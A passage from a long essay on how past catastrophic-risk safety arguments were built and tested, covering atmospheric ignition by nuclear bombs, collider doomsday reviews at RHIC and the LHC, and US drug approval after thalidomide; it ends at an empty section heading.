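A bomb that fissioned 1,400 tonnes of fuel completely would have a yield of about 27,000 megatons, more than 500 times that of the largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Union's 50-megaton "Tsar Bomba" of 1961. The 1,400-tonne figure assumes that all the bomb's energy heats that one sphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1 per cent would be available, because a fission bomb gives off most of its energy as radiation. That raises the requirement to about 140,000 tonnes. The Trinity bomb had a yield of about 20 kilotons, so it must have split about a kilogram of its plutonium, roughly a hundred-millionth of the amount required.

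"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considers a smaller sphere. If nitrogen fusion produced only carbon and oxygen, these heavier fragments would stop sooner than alpha particles, and a radius of about 7 metres might be enough. The sphere would hold about 1/540 as much air as the larger one, so heating it would take two or three tonnes of completely fissioned fuel, or a few hundred tonnes if only 1 per cent of the energy were usable. But this reaction releases less energy, so with everything else unchanged, the lowest safety factor would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7.

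The fusion bomb that Teller wanted to build was a greater worry than the fission bombs of 1945. Deuterium nuclei have only a single charge and cause little bremsstrahlung, so burning deuterium keeps more of its energy in fast particles and might heat the air more effectively. The limit on how much air a bomb could heat was therefore a strong reason to think the weapons of 1945 would not ignite the atmosphere, but it would not be enough to rule out ignition if weapons kept growing.

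### The effect of Compton scattering

For larger bombs, the calculation relied on a further source of energy loss, the Compton effect, in which an X-ray and an electron exchange energy when they collide. In such a hot gas, the electron usually has more energy than the X-ray, so the X-ray tends to leave with more energy than it had before.

In a small hot region, most X-rays escape without colliding with an electron. They typically travel some tens of metres through air between collisions, so in a region much larger than that, they collide repeatedly and take more energy from the electrons each time. The electrons then take more energy from the nuclei, so the energy loss grows with the size of the burning region.

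A bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, the size mentioned in the abstract, might heat enough air to start a reaction. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculates that the extra energy loss from Compton scattering would stop even this reaction after it had spread a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere. The abstract says that the scattering "will make a chain reaction in air impossible".

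### What the authors left open, and Bridgman's protest

The end of the report is less confident than the abstract. The estimate of how Compton scattering would stop the reaction assumes the burning front is a simple flat wave, and the authors allowed that "some other less simple mode of burning" might maintain itself. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. But because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work "highly desirable".

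They also warned that a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might still be catastrophic worldwide, because of the shock to the earth and the radioactive contamination. Burning all the nitrogen within 200 metres of a bomb would release about 450,000 megatons. Proving that the whole atmosphere could not burn was therefore not enough to prove that a very large bomb was safe.

Percy Bridgman made a similar point in March 1946, five months before the report, when he protested against the Navy's plan to explode a bomb under water. He argued that nobody, however clever, has "imagination enough to envisage what might happen" in conditions so far from anything people have tried before, though he did not claim to have found a reaction that the nuclear physicists had missed. If he was right, no list of reactions could rule out ignition, even under pessimistic assumptions.

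Water is also far denser than air, which speeds up reactions, and it is full of hydrogen. The 1946 report dealt with hydrogen only as steam mixed into air, so its numbers did not cover an explosion in the sea. Bethe's article in the *Bulletin* that March did address water. During the later dispute with Dudley, a note by the *Bulletin*'s editor, quoted by Today I Found Out, gave the main reason for confidence that the sea would not ignite. Ordinary hydrogen fuses with itself only at temperatures and pressures like those inside the sun. Deuterium fuses much more easily, but only about one in 6,000 hydrogen atoms in the sea is deuterium.

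Bridgman's general objection is harder to answer. Weapons designers did later overlook an important reaction, in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954, though it affected the size of the explosion and did not involve burning the air. But his argument would apply to almost any experiment under new conditions, and he gave no way to tell which ones to forbid. The pessimistic method shows how wrong a known quantity would have to be for the conclusion to fail, but it protects much less against an unknown process, unless that process is also subject to the limits on total energy.

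### The measurements at Oak Ridge

The further work came in the early 1950s, while the United States was developing the hydrogen bomb. In 1952, the year of the first hydrogen bomb test, the physicist Gregory Breit gave a report titled "Atmospheric Ignition" at a conference in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Physicists at Oak Ridge also made the first measurements of how often nitrogen nuclei fuse.

To do this, they had to fire nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen fast enough to overcome the repulsion between them. Alexander Zucker, a young physicist, built a cyclotron inside one of the huge magnets that the wartime project had used to separate uranium. A cyclotron uses a magnet to keep charged particles circling while an electric field speeds them up. Zucker used nitrogen atoms stripped of three electrons. According to a history from Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that housed the magnets, the machine took about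 nine months to design and install. Zucker and his colleague Harry Reynolds then measured the cross section and concluded that it was too small to make ignition "a credible threat".

In the Y-12 account, the result meant that the hydrogen bomb could be used without fear for the atmosphere. But Wiescher and Langanke report that Zucker said he and the other experimenters were not told directly why anyone wanted the data, for security reasons. Both accounts may be true if the experimenters guessed the purpose or learned it later. Withholding the purpose can still weaken a safety check, because people who don't know what a measurement is for are less able to notice that it leaves something out.

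The measurements showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the 1946 report assumed. Its central assumption, a cross section of 2 barns, had been pessimistic, as intended. Batzel cited later measurements, published in 1974, at energies near the barrier, where the cross section fell with decreasing energy much as Gamow's theory predicts. He added that stars contain hot nitrogen that has had billions of years to react, yet astronomers had never seen signs of it burning abnormally fast.

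### The recalculations of the 1970s

After Dudley's 1975 article, a calculation at Livermore tested the conclusion in a different way. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) had compared rates of energy gain and loss at fixed temperatures. By the 1970s, computers could simulate an explosion moment by moment as the air heated, burned and cooled.

Batzel described assumptions more extreme than those of 1946. His staff set the nitrogen cross section above the barrier at five times the value implied by the size of the nuclei, and kept it at 1 barn down to energies where fusion almost never happens. They also assumed a 375-megaton bomb, with far more yield for its weight than they thought possible, that released all its energy in a small fraction of a microsecond. In the calculation, the surrounding air burned briefly and went out, adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy.

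Multiplying the 1946 cross section by five would lower the minimum safety factor to about 0.3, which on its own would suggest ignition. The burning still failed in the computer model, because the initial high temperatures near the bomb fell too quickly as energy went into radiation. The conclusion that the atmosphere would not ignite therefore did not depend on the narrow margin at 10 MeV.

In their calculation for the sea, the Livermore staff assumed a 500-megaton explosion and more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium. The water added only 0.006 per cent to the energy of the explosion, or about 30 kilotons. The reaction did not spread even in a model sea of pure heavy water, in which all the hydrogen is deuterium.

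They also examined one of the more complicated modes of burning. The physicist J. R. McNally had proposed that certain fast particles might sustain a chain reaction in air, much as neutrons do in a fission bomb, even if the air as a whole stayed below the ignition temperature. For example, an alpha particle can strike nitrogen and knock out a proton, or strike a rare form of oxygen and knock out a neutron. Batzel replied that the measured cross sections for these reactions were more than ten times too small. The particles also slow down quickly in matter, and side reactions absorb them. McNally's proposal gives some support to the caveat of 1946, since it shows that physicists were still thinking of new ways for air to burn nearly thirty years later.

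In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (1979), two of the Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, instead asked what it would take for a nuclear detonation to travel indefinitely through a planet's atmosphere or ocean. They considered detonations in which the hot matter and its radiation have similar temperatures, which is roughly the case where X-rays stay trapped, and detonations in which the matter is much hotter than the radiation, which is roughly the case where X-rays escape. They also allowed for chain reactions of the kind McNally had in mind.

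They found that neither the earth's air nor its oceans could sustain such a detonation "under any circumstances". An ocean with twenty times the real amount of deuterium, or one in every 300 hydrogen atoms, could burn, but starting it would take an explosion of about 20 million megatons. That is 400,000 times the yield of the Tsar Bomba and 40,000 times the energy that the Livermore staff had used in 1975, which presumably explains why their model seas failed to burn despite being much richer in deuterium.

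A result of this kind is more useful than a bare statement that something is impossible, because it shows what would have to change, and by how much, before the danger became real. Bigger bombs alone would not create the danger.

### Which steps were firm in 1945

Most of the argument rested on physics that was well established before the Trinity test. Physicists had measured the masses of the nuclei, which determine the energy each fusion releases. Gamow's tunnelling theory already explained much about how stars burn. In his official history, Hawkins called the electrical forces between nuclei "among the best understood phenomena of modern physics". Anyone at Los Alamos could also have compared the energy of the planned bomb with the energy needed to heat a large sphere of air, whether or not they did it in the form used in the 1946 report.

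These steps were enough for the Trinity bomb. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of air heated by a nuclear explosion at a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times below 10 MeV. At such temperatures, repulsion keeps almost all nitrogen nuclei apart, so the conclusion would have held even if the assumed 2 barns had been wrong by a factor of five or ten. The two physicists correctly note that nobody in 1945 had the data to rule out ignition by experiment, but the missing data concerned energies that the bomb could barely reach.

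The cross section mattered for much larger weapons, but the physicists of 1945 had only a reasonable estimate of it. Researchers at Oak Ridge measured it in the early 1950s. The claim that no unforeseen mode of burning could occur despite the energy losses had even less support. It became reasonably secure only with the calculations of the 1970s, long after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested their largest bombs.

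Bethe was therefore justified in treating the matter as settled for the bomb they were about to test. In a letter to Fermi, Teller mentioned the "longer extrapolations" behind that test. They were necessary because nobody had measured the cross section, but at Trinity's temperatures even a large error in it would not have changed the answer. Teller was less cautious about the super bomb. In the same letter he ruled out the possibility that it would ignite the air, yet his report of the following August called for more work. Neither man could calculate the chance that the argument itself contained a mistake.

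## Particle colliders and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

A particle collider drives two beams of particles into each other at nearly the speed of light so that physicists can study what comes out. Twice in ten years, people asked whether a collider could destroy the Earth. The first was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State built to collide gold nuclei. The second was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which mostly collides protons.

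Both laboratories published their safety reviews, so outsiders could criticize them, which secrecy had prevented in 1945. The most interesting critics mostly accepted the physics, but asked how small the chance of a catastrophe would have to be to be acceptable, and how far to trust a tiny calculated chance when the calculation may contain a mistake.

### Black holes, vacuum decay and strangelets

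The dispute began in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner about black holes at Brookhaven. Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist, replied that Brookhaven's collider, RHIC, could not credibly make one, but he also mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of unfamiliar matter. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) recounts that he compared them to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but newspapers reported the idea anyway. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, then asked four physicists for a report. The legal study *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that Wilczek was one of them.

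*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of that report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, covers black holes briefly. Even if all the energy of a collision went into the smallest possible space, its gravity would be about 10²² times too weak to form a black hole.

The second fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough disturbance might tip a small region into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

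Most of the report dealt with strangelets. Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Some theorists had suggested that matter that also contained a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet is a small lump of this matter. One with a negative charge would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and repeat the process. Dar and colleagues describe the possible end state as a ball about 100 metres in radius with roughly the mass of the Earth.

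For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to matter, their most stable form would have to be negatively charged, and a collider would have to be able to make them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these unlikely, especially the last two. They cited a comparison between making a strangelet, which is cold and dense, in a hot collision and making an ice cube in a furnace. Under one production model, the chance of RHIC making a typical dangerous strangelet during its lifetime was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

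### What cosmic rays had already tested

The reviewers also had evidence that did not depend on a full theory of strange matter. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding with each other and with planets and stars for billions of years. If such collisions could cause a catastrophe, one should already have happened somewhere.

Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used this argument against vacuum decay in 1983. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ over ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives a chance of at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶ that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay. This limit is based on collisions between iron nuclei. Gold is much rarer in cosmic rays, and counting only gold-like nuclei weakens the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

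The Earth's survival was a poor test of the strangelet risk because most cosmic rays hit the light nuclei of the air, which are unlikely to make strange matter. The Moon was a better test because it has no atmosphere and its rock contains plenty of iron. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that the Moon had survived about 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei on its surface.

But the match with RHIC was imperfect. A cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so whatever it creates moves fast and would probably break apart before coming to rest. In a collider the two beams have equal and opposite momentum, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest and survive. After allowing for this, Jaffe and colleagues got upper limits on the chance of disaster ranging from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, depending on which collisions they counted as equivalent to RHIC's. When they counted only gold-like nuclei at RHIC's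 full energy, the upper limit was 1, so the comparison did not constrain the risk.

Dar and colleagues used a closer natural analogue of a collider, the rare, nearly head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift with the surrounding gas until some of the gas formed a star. The strangelet would then consume the star, causing something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. From this rate, Dar and colleagues derived an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the risk from running RHIC for ten years.

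This argument also had a gap, because a strangelet might survive the roughly ten-millionth of a second needed to do damage at Brookhaven but decay long before any star formed around it. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but considered it contrived. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several other ways the limits could fail, but agreed that none of them weakened the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

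Jaffe and colleagues made the same point in their own defence, arguing that imagining a strangelet that would escape the Moon test does not make one any easier to produce. They also wrote that no limit on the risk is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. This is a good answer to the charge that RHIC was dangerous, but it means the cosmic-ray evidence could not establish safety without the theory.

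### Multiplying by everyone alive

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, argued in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that a risk of killing everyone should not be judged against the risks people ignore in their own lives. Most people would ignore a personal risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in fifty million, but the same chance of killing all six billion people then alive gives an expected loss of 120 deaths. The weakest of the main limits from the Moon, 10⁻⁵, gives 60,000. Kent thought it obvious that nobody would have authorized RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people.

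The same arithmetic applies to the limit of three in a million that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed more people than that on an average day, so somebody who counted only the living could have defended the limit if the bomb was likely to end the war even a day sooner. Counting future generations would make the limit much harder to defend. A physics experiment has no comparable benefit to weigh against the risk.

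Kent stressed that these are the largest losses the evidence allows, and that the true risk may well be zero. He objected that physicists had called the limits reassuring in themselves. The first version of the Brookhaven report described limits of roughly one in 10,000 and one in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the four physicists removed the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not seek a new authorization on the basis of the revised report, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original.

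He also worked out what a consistent standard might be. British rules for nuclear waste allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Scaling that to the world's population would limit the chance of killing everyone to around 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or around 10⁻²² if future generations count equally.

Álvaro De Rújula, who led a CERN panel on the question, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the probability by the world's population was "absurd". That is hard to accept, since insurers and safety regulators routinely make the same kind of calculation. A better reply was that people already face a larger natural risk. The chance of an asteroid big enough to threaten human survival hitting the Earth is perhaps 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per year, and some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed treating any smaller risk as acceptable. Kent answered that living with a danger we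 can't avoid doesn't justify adding another that we could.

His figures make the cosmic-ray limits look weak without making RHIC look dangerous. They show that confidence in RHIC's safety had to rest mainly on the theory of strange matter. The cosmic-ray argument had been appealing because it meant people would not need to rely on that theory.

### Only survivors can look back

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identifies a different problem with inferring safety from the Earth's survival. Observers can exist only where no catastrophe has yet wiped them out. Even if vacuum decay sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few remaining observers would all find that their planet had survived so far. The Earth's long history is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

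Looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed us solves part of the problem. If a strangelet or black hole had consumed Mars, its gravity would still disturb the other planets, and we would be here to notice. This helps with the fears about strangelets and black holes, but not with vacuum decay, because the destruction would travel at the speed of light and reach us without warning.

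Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation to put an upper limit on how often vacuum decay could occur. If regions of space were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using estimates of how many habitable planets formed at each time, they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than once in about a billion years. They combined this with the Brookhaven report's estimate that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, which gave an upper limit of 10⁻¹² on the annual risk from accelerators. By Kent's method, that is less than one expected death per century.

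In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent disputed both steps. If catastrophes destroy planets only after they form, a late planet has the same chance of surviving any given period as an early one, so we can't infer how frequent such catastrophes are from the Earth's formation date. The calculation works only if a catastrophe also prevents later planets from forming. Kent added that on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report, the factor of 1,000 falls to 10.

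The first objection is right about strangelets, black holes and asteroids. It seems weaker for vacuum decay, which would permanently ruin a region and was the case where Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument. The second objection is harder to answer, and it leaves the 10⁻¹² figure without firm support.

### The LHC and the dense stars

In 1999 Wilczek dismissed the risk of black holes because gravity is far too weak at the scale of a collider. This assumption, one of those behind the first reassurance, looked less certain within about two years. In theories where space has extra dimensions too small to notice, gravity may become much stronger at very short distances, and by 2001 physicists were publishing papers on how the LHC might make black holes. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) attributes the change to advances in string theory.

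Most physicists still saw no danger, because they expected such a black hole to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes would lose energy. But nobody has observed Hawking radiation. CERN asked five physicists, four of them its own, to update its 2003 safety review, and they produced *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008).

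"Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions" calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays had hit the Earth since it formed with at least the LHC's collision energy. The LHC's two main detectors would each record about 10¹⁷ collisions. Cosmic rays had therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and about a billion on the Sun.

The difference in speed mattered here too. Black holes from cosmic rays would be moving fast, while some of those from the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore worked through what would happen if black holes did not evaporate:

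- If they carried an electric charge, ordinary electrical forces would stop them inside the Earth, or inside the Sun if they were heavier. They would have been collecting there for billions of years without doing visible harm.
- If they were neutral, they would pass straight through both. The survival of the Earth and Sun would then prove nothing about slow black holes from a collider.
- White dwarfs and neutron stars, the collapsed remains of burnt-out stars, are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. Many of these stars are more than a billion years old.

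The rest of the argument depends on how fast a trapped black hole would grow, which depends on the distance below which gravity becomes unusually strong. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to damage the Earth. If it is greater, the black hole could grow faster, but then white dwarfs would not have survived as long as they have. The survival of these stars rules out stable black holes for any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, so the two ranges overlap and leave no dangerous case. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

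The LHC also needed a new safety argument about strangelets. Dar and colleagues had warned that their supernova limit would be about 53,000 times weaker for the LHC's collisions between lead nuclei, because cosmic rays of the required energy are so rare. That would have raised the upper limit on the risk to about one in a thousand for a ten-year run. Ellis and colleagues relied instead on measurements from RHIC. The particles produced there fitted a simple thermal model, which implied that the LHC would make even fewer strangelets than RHIC, if it made any.

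A new collider can require a new safety analysis. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) carried out a similar black-hole analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these reviews have a limitation in common, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out while the LHC was nearing completion. A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion gives the chance on the condition that its argument is sound. The argument may not be sound. Counting both possibilities, and reading the upright bar as "if the argument is", the full probability is

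$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{sound}) \times P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{flawed}) \times P(\text{flawed})$$

The first term covers the case the report describes. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed times the chance of disaster if it is.

Suppose the reported chance of disaster is one in a billion, the chance that the report contains a serious flaw is one in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if it does is also one in 1,000. The case where the report is sound then contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. With 6.5 billion people alive, the expected loss rises from about 6 deaths to about 6,500. Even if the reported figure were 10⁻⁴⁰ or zero, the total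 would still be about one in a million.

This applies to Bethe's remark that igniting the atmosphere was "not a matter of probabilities", which was about the first term. It also applies to a claim by Michelangelo Mangano. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that he spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that number as an overall probability.

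Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments fail. One statistical model suggested that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The rate may be lower in physics, but many flawed papers are never retracted. The supernova argument for RHIC had about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance that at least one was wrong.

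Their most relevant example is the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, in which the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, usually given as 6, but the bomb produced 15. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had counted on lithium-6 to supply tritium for the fusion reaction and treated lithium-7 as nearly inert, but lithium-7 also produced tritium when struck by fast neutrons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

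Castle Bravo's designers were experts in a well-funded field and knew that the stakes were high, yet they left out a reaction that mattered. The ignition report came from the same laboratory and depended on a similar list of reactions. But Castle Bravo's predicted yield was wrong by a factor of about 2.5. An error of that size would have erased the narrow margin that the ignition report found at 10 MeV, but it would have made no difference at the temperatures of the Trinity test, where the margin was large. A large margin protects against errors of ordinary size, so a safety argument is less likely to have a flaw big enough to matter than to have any flaw at all.

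For the LHC, Ord and colleagues took a purely illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. To stay within it, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If only one argument in 10,000 of this quality is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and concluded that CERN's report should not settle the question.

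This is the weakest part of their case, because the conclusion depends almost entirely on a probability that they admit nobody knows how to estimate. A flaw in a safety argument does not usually make the disaster likely. When Wilczek's reason for dismissing black holes no longer held, no dangerous black holes appeared, and physicists had other reasons to think them harmless. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the expected loss in the earlier example would drop back to about 13 deaths. But someone has to argue for the lower number, and the collider reviews did not try to.

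Ord and colleagues credited Giddings and Mangano with the best remedy, which is to combine arguments so that a later one holds if an earlier one fails. If three independent arguments each had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. The black-hole arguments are not fully independent, however. The process that would neutralize a charged black hole follows from much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, so a mistake about one might be a mistake about both. The evidence from dense stars is the most independent of the three, since it does not depend on either being right.

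One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this worry as "Pascal's mugging", in which a large enough imagined loss outweighs any improbability. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. Mechanisms had been proposed for the colliders, however unlikely, so those risks did not obviously cancel. Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the 10 per cent chance that they were right would raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

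### The lawsuits and the starting dates

Neither laboratory agreed to a moratorium. Jaffe and colleagues saw "no reason to delay" RHIC, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* points out that a delay could have benefited CERN, RHIC's rival. The experiments were due to begin in the autumn of 1999, but the first collisions came in June 2000. The ordinary difficulties of starting a new machine seem to have caused the delay.

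In March 2008 Wagner and a second plaintiff, Luis Sancho, asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American participation in the LHC until after a further safety review. The judge dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, because the American share of the project was too small for the environmental law the plaintiffs relied on to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. The European Court of Human Rights had also refused an emergency request to stop the machine, and none of these courts held a trial on the physics.

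CERN sent the first beams around the LHC on 10 September 2008, before the Hawaiian judge had ruled. Nine days later a faulty electrical connection damaged dozens of magnets, and the machine did not run again until November 2009. Its research programme recovered from the delay. A similar wait for the further analysis that Ord and colleagues wanted would have been expensive, but physicists could still have run the experiment.

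## New drugs: thalidomide, approval before sale, and the price of delay

The United States kept the sedative thalidomide off the market without anyone having to call for a moratorium, because a company may not sell a new drug there until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows it. Delay is the default, and the company bears the burden of proof. Some advocates of licensing for AI models cite this system as a precedent. It has also run long enough for economists to estimate the losses caused by delay.

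### Sixty days at a time

The German company Chemie Grünenthal released thalidomide in the late 1950s, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness as well as sleeplessness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. In September 1960, Merrell, a company in Cincinnati, applied to sell it in the United States.

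The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA on 1 August. In an oral history published by the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors gave it to her, their newest reviewer, because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill.

At that time a company could start selling a drug if the FDA raised no objection within sixty days. A reviewer who found the application incomplete could restart the sixty days by writing to the company with a list of what was missing. Kelsey sent her first such letter on 10 November 1960, just before the deadline. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* reports that she found both the animal and the human studies incomplete and saw no work on long-term safety. Many of the thirty or so doctors' reports struck her as testimonials. The FDA's pharmacologist worried that animals might tolerate huge doses only because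 they absorbed so little of the drug.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet, after taking thalidomide for some time. She asked Merrell to question the doctors who were testing the drug. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had already seen the letter but had not mentioned it to her. In May she wrote to him that the company had not been forthright.

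Kelsey reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves, it might also harm a fetus exposed for longer. She asked for case histories of women who had taken it throughout pregnancy. Merrell had only a study from late pregnancy and offered to print a warning on the label instead of doing a new study. Murray kept pressing for approval before Christmas, the best season for selling sedatives.

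Neither the study nor the label would have helped much. According to Vargesson, thalidomide damages an embryo roughly 20 to 36 days after fertilization, so a study of late pregnancy could not have detected the damage, and many women would not yet have known they were pregnant when they needed the warning.

On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Kelsey would have had to let the drug through if she had needed to prove that it was dangerous, because her objections, she said later, had rested on "theoretical grounds", mainly the lack of evidence that it was safe.

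### The countries that did not wait

Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children, by Vargesson's count. Many had shortened or missing limbs, and others had damage to the eyes, ears, heart or kidneys. Up to 40 per cent of those severely affected died in infancy, and nobody knows how many miscarriages the drug caused.

More of the usual animal testing might not have prevented this. Routine tests on rodents had found the drug non-toxic, according to *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy*. Mice later proved less sensitive to it than rabbits or monkeys. The decisive evidence came from babies born in countries that had allowed the drug, so Kelsey's delay protected Americans partly because people elsewhere had taken it first. If every country had waited for the tests then in use, thalidomide might eventually have passed them.

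The delay did not protect all Americans. Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors as an "investigational" product, and told some of them that they need not bother much with records. Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us* cites FDA figures from 1962 showing that nearly 20,000 patients received the drug, of whom 624 were pregnant. The official count of affected American births was 17, about half of them to mothers who had obtained the drug abroad.

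Kelsey doubted that there were many more. USA Thalidomide Survivors (2023), a campaign group, estimates that 100 to 200 American survivors are alive. It also reports that the journalist Jennifer Vanderbes has found signs in FDA records that investigators missed dozens of babies. The true figure is probably above 17, since many patients never learned what they had taken. It is hard to say how far above, because similar deformities have other causes and the survivors whom the group has located identified themselves.

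The loose American trial may have slowed the discovery in Germany that thalidomide caused limb defects. Kelsey recalled that a German researcher, H. Weicker, had asked American medical centres about unusual limb defects, and only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, reported any. Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, so he concluded that it could not be the cause.

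### The 1962 amendments and the present sequence

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on high drug prices and dubious claims for new medicines. His bill was making little progress until the thalidomide story broke, and then Congress passed it unanimously. Under the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, a company had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and it could no longer sell a new drug just because the FDA had not objected. The FDA also gained control over trials in people, and doctors had to get patients' consent before giving them an unapproved drug.

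Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, object that these requirements would not have prevented a disaster like thalidomide. They have a point about the effectiveness requirement, because thalidomide worked as a sedative. They are less convincing about the requirements for trials, since about half of the 17 official American cases came from tablets Merrell had distributed with hardly any supervision.

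A new drug now normally goes through these stages:

- **Animal and laboratory tests.** The company sends the results to the FDA with a plan for human trials, which may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Since 2022 companies have been able to use other methods in place of some animal tests.
- **Phase 1.** A few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose.
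- **Phase 2.** Up to a few hundred patients take it, which gives a first indication of whether it works.
- **Phase 3.** Hundreds or thousands of patients take part in trials that usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.
- **Review.** FDA scientists examine the evidence, usually for six to ten months once they accept the application, and approve the drug, refuse it or ask for more.
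- **Monitoring after sale.** Companies must report harmful reactions, and doctors and patients can report them too. The FDA can add warnings, restrict use or seek withdrawal.

Monitoring is necessary because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26 per cent chance of including even one case.

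### What the waiting cost

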